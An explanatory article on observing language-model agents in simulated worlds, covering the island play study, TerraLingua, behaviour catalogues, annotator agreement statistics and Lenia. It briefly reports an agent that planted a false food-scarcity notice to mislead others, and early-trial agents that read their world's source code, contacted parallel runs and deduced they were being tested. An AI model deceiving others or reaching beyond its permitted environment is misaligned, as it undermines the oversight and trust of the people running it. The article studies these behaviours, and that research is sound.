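# AI Zoology and the Study of Emergent Behaviour in Simulated Agent Populations

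## What is AI zoology?

AI zoology is an informal name for watching artificial agents in a simulated world and cataloguing what they do, much as a field biologist does with animals. Researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin built one such world and describe it in *TerraLingua* (2026). Programs that run on large language models move about a flat grid scattered with food, where they eat, pass energy to one another, send messages, reproduce and eventually die. They can also leave pieces of text that remain in the world after they die. The simulation produces far more text than a person could read, so the researchers give the logs to a separate language model, the "AI Anthropologist", which labels what each agent did, describes the groups that formed and traces how the texts changed. It works only from the logs and cannot influence the agents.

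The observer can also be a person. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich followed the daily runs of the AI Village as an outside field observer. The Village is a project in which several language-model agents, each with its own computer, pursue a shared goal and talk in a group chat.

### Basic terms

An *agent* is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions over time. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave an AI coding assistant a body on a simulated island with raised platforms, two peaks, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent receives a text list of these objects, with their positions, sizes and colours, and replies with commands such as MoveTo, Jump, Pickup or Throw. The island has no score, and nobody assigns the agent a task.

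A *population* is a set of agents that researchers study together. Its members may interact, as they do on the TerraLingua grid, or they may run separately in identical worlds. The thirteen agents in the main island study never met, because each had its own copy of the island.

A *run* is one simulation from start to finish. An island run lasted thirty hours. Euronews (2026) reported that the company Emergence AI ran five worlds of ten agents each for just over two weeks. Repeated runs from the same starting point show how much of a result is due to chance. Twelve of the thirteen island agents recorded a way of jumping onto the raised platforms, while the other never got onto one. A researcher who had seen only that agent's run might have concluded that these agents cannot climb.

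An agent's *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the agent observes into an action. In a simple grid world, a policy might turn "food two cells to the north" into "step north". Policies can evolve, and researchers in artificial life were evolving programs long before language models existed. *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes a world of 1024 × 1024 cells and 10,000 agents in which intelligent behaviour appeared without explicit goals or reward signals. Policies can also come from *reinforcement learning*, a kind of training that adjusts a policy so that it collects more of a numerical reward. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a trading program that learns to maximise long-term profit and picks up peculiar short-term strategies from the market's responses to its own trades.

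A *language-model agent* uses a large language model to make decisions, given a prompt, a memory and tools. The island agents are language-model agents whose memory consists of text files. Their context resets every hour, so an agent carries only what it has written down into the next hour. The model's weights never change during a run.

*Emergent behaviour* is a pattern that arises as agents act and that nobody wrote into their rules, instructions or reward. A file in each island agent's workspace describes the agent as curious, easily bored and interested in exploring, so exploring is not in itself emergent. Bowling is a better candidate. No prompt mentions any sport, but one agent set up ten blocks in a triangle and rolled the rock at them. Other emergent patterns exist only in groups, so nobody could find them by testing one model at a time. *Group size effects and collective misalignment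 in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, 2026) reports that interaction among language models can magnify individual models' biases, create new ones or overturn individual preferences, and that these effects change nonlinearly with group size.

### Observation, benchmarks and experiments

A benchmark is a fixed task with a score, such as labelling a set of images or winning at chess. It lets engineers compare systems and improve them. Rahwan and colleagues grant that this has produced excellent progress, but argue that methods for maximising performance are poor at finding out how a system behaves. In *The Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 interview in Quanta Magazine, Rahwan described a hypothetical case in which driverless cars have eliminated 90 per cent of fatal accidents, but among the remaining deaths, one manufacturer's cars kill far fewer passengers and twice as many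 pedestrians. Each car could pass its certification tests, so the tests alone would not reveal this pattern.

An experiment begins with a hypothesis. The researcher changes one thing, keeps the rest the same and compares the results. Observation usually comes earlier, when researchers don't yet know which hypotheses are worth testing.

Cloos and colleagues used all three methods on the same agents. They first replayed recorded runs, noted what happened, and used their notes to build an ethogram, a list of defined kinds of behaviour. Then they gave each of the thirteen experienced agents one hour on each of four goals and compared their scores with those of thirteen newcomers. Eight experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, compared with two newcomers. Experienced agents also placed an average of 10.3 objects on the taller peak, compared with 3.5 for newcomers. The two groups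 scored about the same at building a single tall tower. Finally, in the experiments, the researchers erased one piece of knowledge from an agent's memory files and repeated the tests on all four goals. One agent had learned that throwing the rock hard enough creates new cubes. Without its notes on this, it built two towers instead of six, and its other three scores did not change.

The agents also found that a block thrown mid-jump flies much higher than one thrown from the ground. This is the best argument for watching first, because Cloos and colleagues, who built the simulator, did not know this was possible and so could not have set out to test for it.

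Rahwan and colleagues argue that inspecting a program is no substitute for studying its behaviour, because the code is often a trade secret, a trained network is hard to interpret even for its makers, and interaction with other agents can produce behaviour that nobody could predict precisely from the source code. Rahwan told Quanta Magazine that a washing machine's behaviour is uninteresting because its design accounts for nearly all of it. A program that only reposts messages is hardly more intelligent than a washing machine, but its effects among people and other programs are much harder to predict.

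A weakness of observation is that it easily turns into a collection of good stories. In *Naturalism in the study of LLMs*, Carrigan quotes the writer Larissa Schiavo, who recommends long, unstructured watching of language models but adds that good naturalists notice recurring patterns, name them, and pass questions on to people who build controlled evaluations.

### Tinbergen's four questions

The question of why an agent behaves as it does has several meanings. Nikolaas Tinbergen, a founder of ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour, distinguished four of them. Rahwan and colleagues applied all four to machines in their 2019 paper.

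| Question | Asked of an animal | Asked of a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Function | How does the behaviour help the animal survive and reproduce? | What does the behaviour do for people, so that they keep or copy the machine? |
| Mechanism | What triggers and produces the behaviour at this moment? | Which algorithm, sensors and surroundings produce it? |
| Development | How did this individual acquire it? | Which design choices, training data or experience gave it to this machine? |
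| Evolutionary history | Which ancestors and past pressures shaped it? | Which earlier designs and decisions does it inherit? |

A full account of a bird's song must explain both how the bird learned it and how selection shaped it in the species. *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents* (2021) groups function and evolutionary history as "why" questions, and mechanism and development as questions about how an individual learns and performs the behaviour. It also warns that simulations with hand-written interaction rules suit only the "why" questions. A simulation in which agents are programmed to flock cannot show how animals develop that behaviour.

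Rahwan and colleagues judged that computer scientists had made good progress on mechanism and development but had paid less attention to function and evolution. The analogy with animals is also weakest for function and evolution. An animal inherits once, from two parents, whereas a software update can pass one change in driving behaviour to millions of cars at once. The function of a machine's behaviour mostly depends on human institutions. A trading strategy, for example, spreads because its developers take it to their next employer or because a rival reverse-engineers it. But in a simulated world with births and deaths, function can have its ordinary biological meaning. On the TerraLingua grid, an agent that is better at getting food is more likely to live long enough to reproduce.

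The mid-jump throw is a convenient test case for all four questions, and its *development* is on record. In its thirteenth hour, one agent jumped, threw a block straight up at the top of the jump, and then threw another from the ground with the same settings. The first block went far higher. The agent wrote down a table of peak heights and a rough formula, and it tested the idea by throwing while falling, which shortened the flight as expected. About half the population found the technique. Cloos and colleagues count six discoverers in one place and seven agents whose memory files report the technique in another. All thirteen agents had started from the same state with the same files, so the difference arose during the runs.

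The *mechanism* lies partly in the simulator, where a block takes on the velocity of the agent that throws it, and partly in the agent's notes. When the researchers erased every mention of the technique from one agent's files, the agent took 19 minutes to land a block on the taller peak, up from 60 seconds. This is good evidence that the note helps cause the behaviour. How the language model gets from reading the note to issuing the command remains unexplained.

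The *function* is harder to state. The island has no food, death or offspring, so the throw cannot help an agent survive. It does let an agent put a block on the peak without climbing, which a full-speed throw from the ground cannot do. Yet the agent that lost its notes on the technique got more objects onto the peak than before, probably because it went back to carrying them up and placing them, which is slower but more reliable. The throw is therefore useful for avoiding the climb but a hindrance to getting many objects onto the peak. It has a function in Rahwan and colleagues' sense only if developers come to favour models that discover such techniques, which a thirty-hour study cannot establish.

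The question of *evolutionary history* has the least complete answer. The agent descends from earlier language models, the human writing in their training data and the coding tool around the model. That writing almost certainly includes much about the physics of thrown objects, so the technique may derive from it even if it is new to the island. Cloos and colleagues compared three Claude models and found that Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as Haiku 4.5 on their measures of play. But this comparison concerns play in general and does not show where this particular throw came from.

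### Names for the field

"AI zoology" has no agreed definition and is hard to find in print. Researchers publish overlapping work under other names, and their aims differ.

*Machine behaviour* is the broadest of these fields, covering news-ranking algorithms, trading programs and driverless cars at three scales: single machines, groups of machines, and mixed groups of machines and people. AI zoology, as described here, mostly concerns the first two. Rahwan traces the idea of machine behaviour to a conversation with Manuel Cebrian in Harvard Yard in October 2017, and says they labelled a field more than they invented one. The programme continues at the Center for Humans and Machines in Berlin, where researchers also study how people perceive machines, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Concept 1*. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still introduces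 the behaviour of language models through the 2019 paper.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, focus on what language-model agents do in practice rather than what models can do in principle. They want to intervene in that behaviour as well as observe it. They treat fairness, safety and privacy as properties of behaviour, which researchers can measure in context and then improve.

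Bülbül's *From the Physics of Society to a Sociology of Artificial Agents* (2026) takes the relation between agents as its unit of study. It proposes the term "artificial social fact" for a pattern that arises from repeated interaction, cannot be reduced to any single agent, and then shapes what other agents do. The essay is a proposal without original data, and it leaves open whether groups of agents should be called societies, though other researchers have proposed criteria. The thirteen solitary islanders would fall outside this sociology but within the field of machine behaviour. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (2026) similarly focuses on what neither individual agents nor their environment can explain in isolation. *Large Language Model Ethology* applies methods from the study of animals to language models in support of alignment, the effort to make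 AI systems act as people intend.

One objection to this vocabulary is that it treats software as alive. According to Rahwan, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson opposes giving machines agency because doing so takes responsibility away from the people who may be misbehaving. Rahwan replies that biologists study the behaviour of ants and single-celled organisms without crediting them with free will. His reply addresses free will more than it addresses responsibility, since a catalogue entry such as "the agent deceived its partner" still leaves out whoever wrote the prompt. Bülbül also cautions against assuming that when an agent produces the words "I trust you", they mean what they do between people. *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) takes a middle position, in which researchers study agents as behavioural actors without mistaking them for humans, and regulators still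 govern them as engineered systems.

### Agents as subjects and as stand-ins for people

Many researchers fill simulated worlds with agents to learn about people. Holme and Tsvetkova (2025), in *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences*, trace this use back to the first programmable computers. The ENIAC began operating just after the Second World War, and about five years later a doctoral student presented the first social-science thesis based on computer simulation. Political scientists soon had a program that simulated American presidential elections. Language models have renewed interest in this approach. According to the magazine Shaastra, the behavioural scientist James He studied whether groups of chatbots could mimic collective human behaviour, and in 2024 he co-founded a London company, Artificial Societies, based on that research.

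Holme and Tsvetkova distinguish using AI as a "digital twin" of people or institutions from studying AI agents as social actors. Both kinds of research can use the same software and even the same run, but they need different evidence. Zhang and colleagues mention a virtual village whose language-model agents organised a Valentine's Day party. To treat the party as a finding about people, a researcher has to compare it with what real villagers do. Treating it as a finding about agents requires repeated runs and knowledge of what the prompts had already suggested. If the agents act in a way that no human group would, the simulation has failed as a model of people, but that behaviour may be the most interesting result for a researcher studying agents.

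Agent behaviour that resembles human behaviour is harder to interpret than behaviour that differs from it. Language models learn from human writing, so one would expect agents built on them to throw parties and hold meetings. This behaviour is weak evidence that people in the same situation would do the same, and equally weak evidence that the agents do it for human reasons.

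## How is agents' behaviour recorded and labelled?

A simulation can record everything that happens in it, which no biologist can do with animals in the field. Turning that record into a catalogue of behaviour is harder. Researchers choose what to log, divide the log into episodes, draw up a list of labels, have an annotator read the record and assign the labels, and check the result. The annotator was a language model for both the island and the TerraLingua grid.

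### From log to catalogue

Cloos and colleagues kept three records of every run on the island. The simulator saved the state of the world at each tick, its smallest unit of time, so researchers can replay any moment. The transcript contains the agent's reasoning, its commands and the observations that came back. The memory files contain the notes the agent chose to write. The log in *TerraLingua* has one line per agent per timestep, with the agent's action, any message it sent, its short private memory note and what it could see, including its remaining energy and time.

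Several records are better than one because each can mislead when read alone. One agent in *TerraLingua* left a notice warning that food was scarce in the south. The notice alone didn't show whether the agent was lying or mistaken, but in its reasoning the agent wrote that it wanted to mislead the others so they would leave the path clear.

An agent's own account can also be wrong about what happened. One islander noted in its memory that it had juggled two blocks for ten cycles without a drop. It then tried fifty cycles, and its program logged fifty successes in 2.4 seconds. A single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to rise and fall, so the agent had mostly been grabbing the blocks again before they left its reach. The agent noticed the error, cancelled the record and eventually managed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds. Before that correction, an annotator with only the memory files would have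 catalogued a skill the agent did not have. World states are therefore the best evidence of what an agent did, and its reasoning text is mainly useful for working out its intentions.

Annotators then divide the log into segments to label. On the island, the annotator divides each hour into back-to-back spans of at least five minutes and gives each span one label. Anything shorter goes into a neighbouring span. The resulting timelines show how agents spent their time but omit brief acts, including half a minute of real juggling. The TerraLingua annotator marks single moments and longer stretches separately, and these can overlap.

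The list of labels is called the ethogram. Each label needs a definition clear enough for different observers to apply it in the same way. On the island, a "tall tower" is a single column of at least ten blocks, which leaves little room for disagreement. The TerraLingua list includes "creativity", defined as the creation of novel or unexpected ideas or artifacts, and two careful readers could easily disagree about what qualifies. Both teams drew up their lists after looking through early or recorded runs, then kept them fixed so that they could compare runs. With a fixed list, observers can record a kind of behaviour that isn't on it only under a leftover label such as "other" or "unexpected". Methods that count kinds of behaviour without fixed labels are meant to avoid this limitation.

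Both teams used language models to label behaviour because there was too much text for people to read. Thirteen islanders produced a total of 390 hours of transcript, and agents can write thousands of texts in a single TerraLingua run. Researchers can check a model's labels by comparing them with another record of the same run, by running a second pass to audit the first, or by measuring how often independent annotators agree.

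### The island study

The thirteen agents ran on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, with the model Claude Opus 4.7. They never interacted, so the study provides no evidence about social behaviour.

Nobody assigned the agents a task, but the setup kept them active. A program started each session with the word "Begin", and whenever an agent stopped, an automatic message asked it to continue doing whatever it wanted. Every hour the session restarted and the objects returned to their original places. Five minutes before each restart, another message told the agent to update its memory files. Cloos and colleagues added the hourly restarts because agents without them became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. The thirty hours of steady activity are therefore partly a result of this schedule.

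The researchers also had to restrict what the agents could access. In early trials, some agents read the source code of their world, and others found parallel runs and began interacting with them. Some worked out from the surrounding folders that they were subjects of an experiment and began writing notes about what it was testing. In the final runs, each agent could access only its own files and its own island.

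#### The ethogram and its annotator

The ethogram has twenty specific labels in five categories.

| Category | Labels |
|---|---|
| Building | tower, tall tower, stairs, pyramid, other structure |
| Ground pattern | drawing, mandala, constellation, spiral, letter |
| Sport | basketball, bowling, ring tossing, juggling |
| Climbing | reaching the Peak, reaching the Spire (the taller peak) |
| Experiment or technique | jumping while moving, throwing mid-jump, placing mid-jump, shattering the rock to make blocks |

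For the timelines, each category also has an "other" label. Three further categories cover time spent only on files, time spent resting, and time when the model provider was unavailable.

Claude Opus 4.7 used this list to label the hourly transcripts, which produced the timelines, and to tabulate the activities each agent had recorded in its final memory files. For the timelines, it was instructed to label the concrete behaviour rather than the agent's broader motive, choose the most specific label that fit, and give evidence for each span. Some choices still involved interpretation. For example, an agent sometimes answered the request to continue with a single full stop and did nothing else. The model labelled this "resting" because agents often presented it in their transcripts as a deliberate break. Such human-like labels can introduce errors.

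Some of the labels can be checked against the position data. Eight agents recorded climbing the Spire, and all eight had stood on it. The one agent that never recorded the technique for jumping onto platforms never stood on one. These matches suggest that the climbing labels are accurate, but no simple measurement can determine whether a ring of blocks is a mandala.

Small differences in definition also change the counts. Seven agents' files mention the mid-jump throw, but only six agents count as having discovered it. To count, an agent had to explain that the block takes on the velocity of the agent's body, and run a test that ruled out the extra height of the release as the explanation. None of the thirteen agents using Sonnet 4.5 or the thirteen using Haiku 4.5 met this standard, but they had only ten hours, and only three of the Opus agents had met it by then.

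For this discovery, the researchers could compare the agent's explanation with the simulator's code. A thrown object's launch velocity is the sum of the requested throw, a fixed upward push, and 0.35 times the velocity of the agent's body. An AI coding assistant added the body-velocity term while writing the code for the island, though the designers had not asked for it. One agent, whose reasoning the researchers traced in detail, had the right mechanism but never measured the 0.35.

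#### Differences between agents and models

Eight agents reached the Spire, the earliest in its second hour and the latest in its thirtieth. Three of them stacked a column of blocks against it, and the other five used the rock as a step. Only four agents built a tall tower. Agent 12 spent most of its run laying out figures on the ground, including a butterfly, an anchor and a sailboat. It checked a list of what it had already made and chose something new.

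Agent 12's memory files suggest that it specialised in drawing because of an early mistake rather than a taste for drawing. Early on, it recorded as "verified" that jumping barely lifts the body, and it later advised itself not to waste time on climbing. Both notes were wrong, but they stayed in the files and reappeared at the start of every session, so one bad measurement probably kept the agent from trying a whole category of behaviour. The label "ground pattern" is correct but doesn't explain the specialisation.

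Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents on OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi Code with Kimi K2.6. Both groups did far fewer kinds of things. Only one Codex agent reported building a tower, no Kimi agent reported a ground pattern, and only one of the ten reported reaching the Spire. The Codex agents spent more time on their files or resting. Both groups used a different coding assistant as well as a different model, so the model may not account for the whole difference.

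The comparison of three Claude models avoids that problem and uses a separate set of labels for play. The annotator, Claude Opus 5, looked for four signatures: rules the agent imposed on itself, activities it repeated with variations, make-believe, and goals it was willing to change or drop. It saw three runs at a time, one per model, with the models' names removed. Every episode had to include an action with a visible result in the world, so talk alone did not count as play. Scores are summed over all episodes, so Opus 4.7's score, about five times Haiku's, could reflect more frequent play, more elaborate play, or both.

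A further pass over 23 thirty-hour runs catalogued 682 play episodes, or about 38 per run for Claude, 22 for Kimi and 15 for GPT-5.5. The prompt explicitly allowed a finding of no episodes, which should have reduced the pressure to over-report play. But it also called for an exhaustive report, which increases that pressure.

#### Runs without the "be curious" file

The file describing the agent as curious and easily bored may have caused the agents to explore. To test this, Cloos and colleagues ran five more Claude agents without the file and with a much shorter system prompt. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities.

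This is fairly good evidence that the file was not needed. It does not mean that the agents acted without any prompting, because the memory templates and the rest of the setup stayed in place. The comparison is also coarse, with only five runs, and it relies on which activities each agent recorded, so it could miss a change in how long or how eagerly the agents pursued them.

#### Testing whether the agents had learned

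Agents often write in their memory files that they have learned something, and Cloos and colleagues tested these claims by comparing experienced agents with newcomers. When the goal was to throw a block onto the Spire without climbing, more than half the newcomers failed, compared with three of the thirteen experienced agents. Both groups used the same model weights, so the experienced agents' advantage had to come from their memory files.

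Experience did not always help. When asked to build the tallest tower they could, two experienced agents built towers only four blocks high, shorter than any newcomer's. Agent 7, one of the weaker builders, had written that placing blocks was unreliable and that it should build towers by throwing them. When the researchers erased this belief from its files, it built significantly taller towers.

The researchers also removed the notes on rock-shattering and the mid-jump throw from two other agents' files, and again ran the edited and original versions five times on every goal. Removing the rock-shattering notes lowered only the tower count. If the editing itself had damaged the file, the agent's performance would probably have fallen on every goal. The agents had therefore learned something they could use later, and it was recorded in specific sentences. The main limit is that the researchers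 chose the three agents and the repeats tested the same files, so the results do not show how often such notes matter in agents generally.

### TerraLingua

Unlike the islanders, the agents in *TerraLingua* live together and can die. Their world is a grid of 50 × 50 cells, and an agent that walks off one side reappears on the other. Each run starts with 20 agents and lasts at most 3,000 timesteps. An agent starts with 50 units of energy, loses one every timestep, and dies when it runs out or after 100 timesteps. An agent that gets no food or gifts therefore dies halfway through its possible lifespan. A parent uses 50 units of energy to produce a child, plus whatever it gives the child to start with.

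The agents run on a version of the open model Qwen trained on output from DeepSeek-R1. They see only nearby cells and, in the standard version, remember one previous timestep and a short note to themselves. Each agent also has numerical scores for traits such as honesty, dominance and agreeableness, which its children inherit with small random changes. The researchers included traits that favour exploitation and dominance partly to offset the cooperative tendencies of commercial language models.

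The world had eight versions, each run five times. The table lists six of the versions. Of the other two, one removed the personality traits and the other took ten units of energy from an agent for each text it created.

| Version | What changes | Average survival (timesteps) | Texts per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | the standard world, with scarce food in patches | 1,671 | 5.31 |
| No motivation | the prompt gives only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.33 |
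| Creative | the prompt urges agents to create and innovate | 108 | 9.62 |
| Long memory | agents see the last 20 timesteps | 755 | 2.84 |
| Abundance | food is plentiful, and agents see the last 20 timesteps | 419 | 3.70 |
| Inert | agents can write texts but cannot see or use them afterwards | 2,251 | 3.29 |

#### The AI Anthropologist

The AI Anthropologist consists of two Claude models. Sonnet 4.5 handles behaviour, groups and novelty, while Haiku 4.5 classifies texts and traces their ancestry. The behaviour labels fall into three classes and apply to both single agents and groups.

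| Class | What it covers | Examples for one agent | Examples for a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | a single timestep | kill, deception, exchange | coalition formed, vote, leader declared |
| Behaviour | several timesteps | foraging, altruism, aggression | punishment, imitation, coordination |
| Emergent phenomenon | a pattern inferred from a longer history | record keeping, specialisation, role switching | division of labour, hierarchy, collective memory |

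"Emergent" has a looser meaning here than usual. The label "creativity" is classed as an emergent phenomenon, but the prompt in the Creative version asks for creativity, so an agent there can receive the label by following its instructions.

Labelling has two stages. In the first, the model reads an agent's log and proposes labels, each with the timesteps involved, a confidence score from 0 to 10 and an exact quotation. The rules are stricter for group behaviours, which need quotations from two different timesteps. In the second stage, the model follows an audit prompt to check every label against the log and pass, revise or reject it. A "kill" label, for example, needs a target and evidence that the attack caused the death.

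The audit is a sensible guard against invented evidence, but it has two weaknesses. It checks only the labels already on the list, so it will not recover behaviour that the first stage missed. Sonnet also performs both stages, so if it applies the wrong definition of altruism in the first, it will probably do so again in the audit.

#### Finding the groups

To identify groups for the annotator to describe, *TerraLingua* builds a network in which every contact between two agents changes the strength of their tie. A sighting adds 0.1, a message 0.5, a gift of energy 1, the exchange of a text 5, and a parent–child relationship 10. A theft subtracts 1, but the method for finding groups ignores minus signs, so agents that repeatedly steal from each other can count as closely connected.

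An algorithm then passes group labels between neighbours in this network over many rounds. An agent keeps any label that makes up a large enough share of those it has received, so it can belong to several groups. The choice of weights strongly affects the groups, since one parent–child link counts as much as a hundred sightings. Ties also add up over the whole run, so a group may include agents that never lived at the same time.

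#### What happened on the grid

The Creative populations wrote the most per agent and died out soonest. They survived 108 timesteps on average, barely longer than the lifespan of the first generation. The agents were probably too busy writing to forage or reproduce much, as they averaged only 0.25 foraging labels and 0.018 reproduction labels each.

More food did not help populations survive longer either. The Abundance version, which also gave agents a longer memory, is best compared with Long memory, where food was scarce. Abundance populations survived 419 timesteps on average, compared with 755 for Long memory. The researchers argue that abundance led agents to defend territory instead of cooperating. Aggression and displays of dominance were more common in the Abundance groups than in any other version. The researchers also suspect that a longer memory overloads the agents' decisions,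 but this cannot explain the gap because agents in both versions had the same memory.

The Inert version, in which agents could not see existing texts, tests the effect of the shared texts. Its agents survived longest, perhaps because they had less to process, but they had the fewest altruism labels (0.31 per agent) and the most aggression labels (0.12). The action log also shows that they took energy from one another far more often than agents in other versions, so this result does not depend only on the annotator. They also formed more groups, 16.6 on average, and those groups had the fewest signs of collective memory and division of labour.

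On average, 41 per cent of the agents in a text's own group read it, compared with 6 per cent of agents outside the group. *TerraLingua* treats this as a sign that groups build their own shared memory. But some of the gap results from how groups are defined, which depends partly on which agents exchange texts and are near one another.

The annotator also traced which texts built on earlier ones. The longest chain of descent averaged 175 steps in the Core version and 51 in the Inert version, where agents could not read existing texts. The difference supports the idea that agents extend texts they can see. In the Inert version, ideas may have passed through messages and memory notes, or the annotator may have mistaken similar texts for related ones.

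Some rules also favour impressive labels. The annotator sorts texts into information, coordination, shared institutions and governance, and must choose the most complex category when several fit. It also scores texts for novelty from 0 to 5, and gave a 4 to an "Energy Sharing Hub" that readers could supposedly activate to transfer energy, although texts in this world cannot do this. The hub was a new idea, but counting it as a working institution would require evidence that agents changed their behaviour because of it.

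### Measuring agreement between annotators

If two annotators label the same material separately, the simplest measure of reliability is how often they agree. The trouble is that they will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose annotators A and B each read 100 stretches of log and decide whether the agents are cooperating.

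| | B: cooperating | B: not cooperating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: cooperating | 65 | 5 | 70 |
| A: not cooperating | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The annotators agree on 65 + 20 = 85 stretches, so observed agreement is 0.85. Chance agreement is how often they would agree if each assigned labels at random but at the same rates as before. Both would choose "cooperating" in 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525 of cases and "not cooperating" in 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075 of cases, for a total of 0.60. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625, or about 0.63, which means the annotators achieved about 63 per cent of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give, and a negative value is worse than chance.

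*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) follows a widely used scale from 1977, on which a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Researchers disagree about the minimum acceptable kappa. *Biases in the Blind Spot* gives 0.67 as the usual minimum for drawing conclusions, while *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) uses 0.60 and notes that many texts argue for 0.80.

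*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) uses two variants of kappa. Weighted kappa treats a near miss on a scale as less serious than a large disagreement, and Fleiss's kappa handles more than two annotators. The study also gave human annotators some questions twice. They gave the same answer 82 per cent of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.69, so a language model can't reasonably be expected to match a person much more closely than that.

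#### The problem of rare labels

Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, can be low even when annotators agree on almost everything, if one label is very common. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts annotated the reasoning of AI agents and agreed 92.6 per cent of the time, yet their kappa was only 0.067. They labelled nearly everything "correct", so chance alone would have produced almost as much agreement. The effect was milder in *Same question, different history* (2026), where two language models labelled 62,096 answers about historical credit as "acknowledgment" or "erasure" and agreed on 97 per cent of them, with a kappa of 0.60. Only about 5 per cent of the answers counted as erasure.

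Both papers treat the low kappa as largely a distortion caused by the rare label. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* therefore adds an adjusted kappa that removes the effect of label frequency. For one pair of experts, the ordinary kappa was −0.014 and the adjusted one 0.841. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* instead emphasises that its annotators agreed that nearly every answer lacked a certain label but disagreed on which few should have it.

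For a catalogue of agent behaviour, ordinary kappa is usually a safer measure than adjusted kappa. If two annotators label the same 1,000 stretches of log and each finds ten cases of deception, but only two of the cases match, they agree on 98.4 per cent of the stretches. The adjusted kappa is about 0.97 and the ordinary kappa is 0.19. The lower figure is a much better guide for readers who want to know how often agents deceive. Deception, killing and votes are rare on the TerraLingua grid, but they are the findings readers remember. A useful report would give agreement for each of these labels separately.

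### How reliable are language models as annotators?

Agreement between annotators varies widely from task to task. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, people and models judged whether a model had stated a certain consideration. Two people agreed with a kappa of 0.737, and every model tested scored above 0.6 against the human consensus. Larger models were not necessarily better, as GPT-4.1-mini scored higher than GPT-5.2-pro. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, three language models given identical prompts reached an average kappa of only 0.118 with one another, so a clear prompt is evidently not enough to make models apply a label in the same way.

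Having the same model label the data again is a weak check on whether its labels are correct. *Argument Quality Annotation and Gender Bias Detection in Financial Communication* (2025) found that repeated runs of one model agreed with each other more than human annotators did, and takes this as confirmation that the labels are reliable. But a model that made the same errors in every run would also agree with itself. The novelty scores in *TerraLingua* have the same limitation, because each is the average of five ratings by one model, and averaging removes random variation but not any bias the ratings share.

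Models may also be better at coarse distinctions than fine ones. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) first used one person and one language model to judge whether answers contained a correction, then replaced the model with a second person. On the yes-or-no question, the model agreed with the first person more closely (kappa 0.76) than the second person did (0.68), and replacing the model did not change the number of corrections in the main finding. On a five-level scale, however, the model tended to miss distinctions that the people made. If this pattern holds for agent behaviour, a model's count of "cooperation" deserves more trust than its division of cooperation into altruism, reciprocity and joint action.

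Neither the island study by Cloos and colleagues nor *TerraLingua* reports how well its annotator agrees with people. *TerraLingua* mentions a comparison with human assessments but gives no results, and it acknowledges that the annotator can misclassify events. Because the annotators' accuracy is unknown, the rates of altruism, division of labour and play are less certain than survival times, thefts of energy and the number of blocks in a tower, which come directly from the simulation.

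Studies also differ in whether a model labels its own behaviour. In its analysis, *Same question, different history* uses only labels from models that had not written the answer. *TerraLingua* uses Claude to label agents that run on a different company's model. On the island, however, Opus 4.7 labelled the transcripts of agents running on Opus 4.7. If the model tends to describe its own idle loops as rest, it may well accept that description when it labels the transcript.

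## How are new kinds of behaviour found and counted?

A fixed list of behaviours puts every unlisted one under "other", so it cannot show how many new kinds have appeared. Researchers can avoid this by measuring behaviour first and sorting the measurements into groups afterwards. Their choice of what to measure still limits what they can find, but less than a list does.

### Classification by form

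Lenia has one of the most detailed catalogues of any simulated world, although its inhabitants are patterns and not agents. It is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change by the same local rule. Each cell holds a value between 0 and 1. At every step, the program takes a weighted average u of the values in a disc around the cell and feeds it into a growth function:

G(u) = 2 exp(−(u − μ)² / 2σ²) − 1

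It then adds a small fraction of G(u) to the cell's value, keeping the result between 0 and 1. The value grows fastest when the average is μ, and σ sets how far the average can stray from μ before the value starts to shrink. Cells therefore fade if their surroundings are too empty or too full. Suitable settings produce blobs that hold together and glide, spin or pulse.

Chan (2018), in *Lenia*, sorted these blobs into more than 400 species and 18 families, using ranks borrowed from biology.

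| Rank | What its members have in common |
|---|---|
| Species | The same form and movement, neighbouring settings and similar measurements; one member can change smoothly into another |
| Genus | The same overall form with different local details; changes between species are abrupt but reversible |
| Family | The same body plan, with the same components in similar arrangements |
| Order | Roughly similar architecture and measurements, such as speed |
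| Class | A similar response to how the disc weights near and distant cells |

Chan measured each pattern's mass (the sum of its cell values), area, density, speed, turning rate, left-right asymmetry, and how widely its mass spread around its centre. A program that moved automatically through the settings collected over 1.2 billion measurements.

The species are at least partly natural groups. When Chan plotted speed against mass for 142,338 combinations of settings, genera formed layers by speed and species formed clusters by mass. But this isn't independent confirmation, because he defined species partly by clustering in the measurements.

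The boundaries between species also blur. With μ fixed at 0.3, a jumping species exists at σ between 0.0468 and 0.0515, and a walking species between 0.0412 and 0.0483. Both persist where the ranges overlap, and just outside the overlap one slowly turns into the other. Some patterns switch between several forms, so their classification depends on when they are observed.

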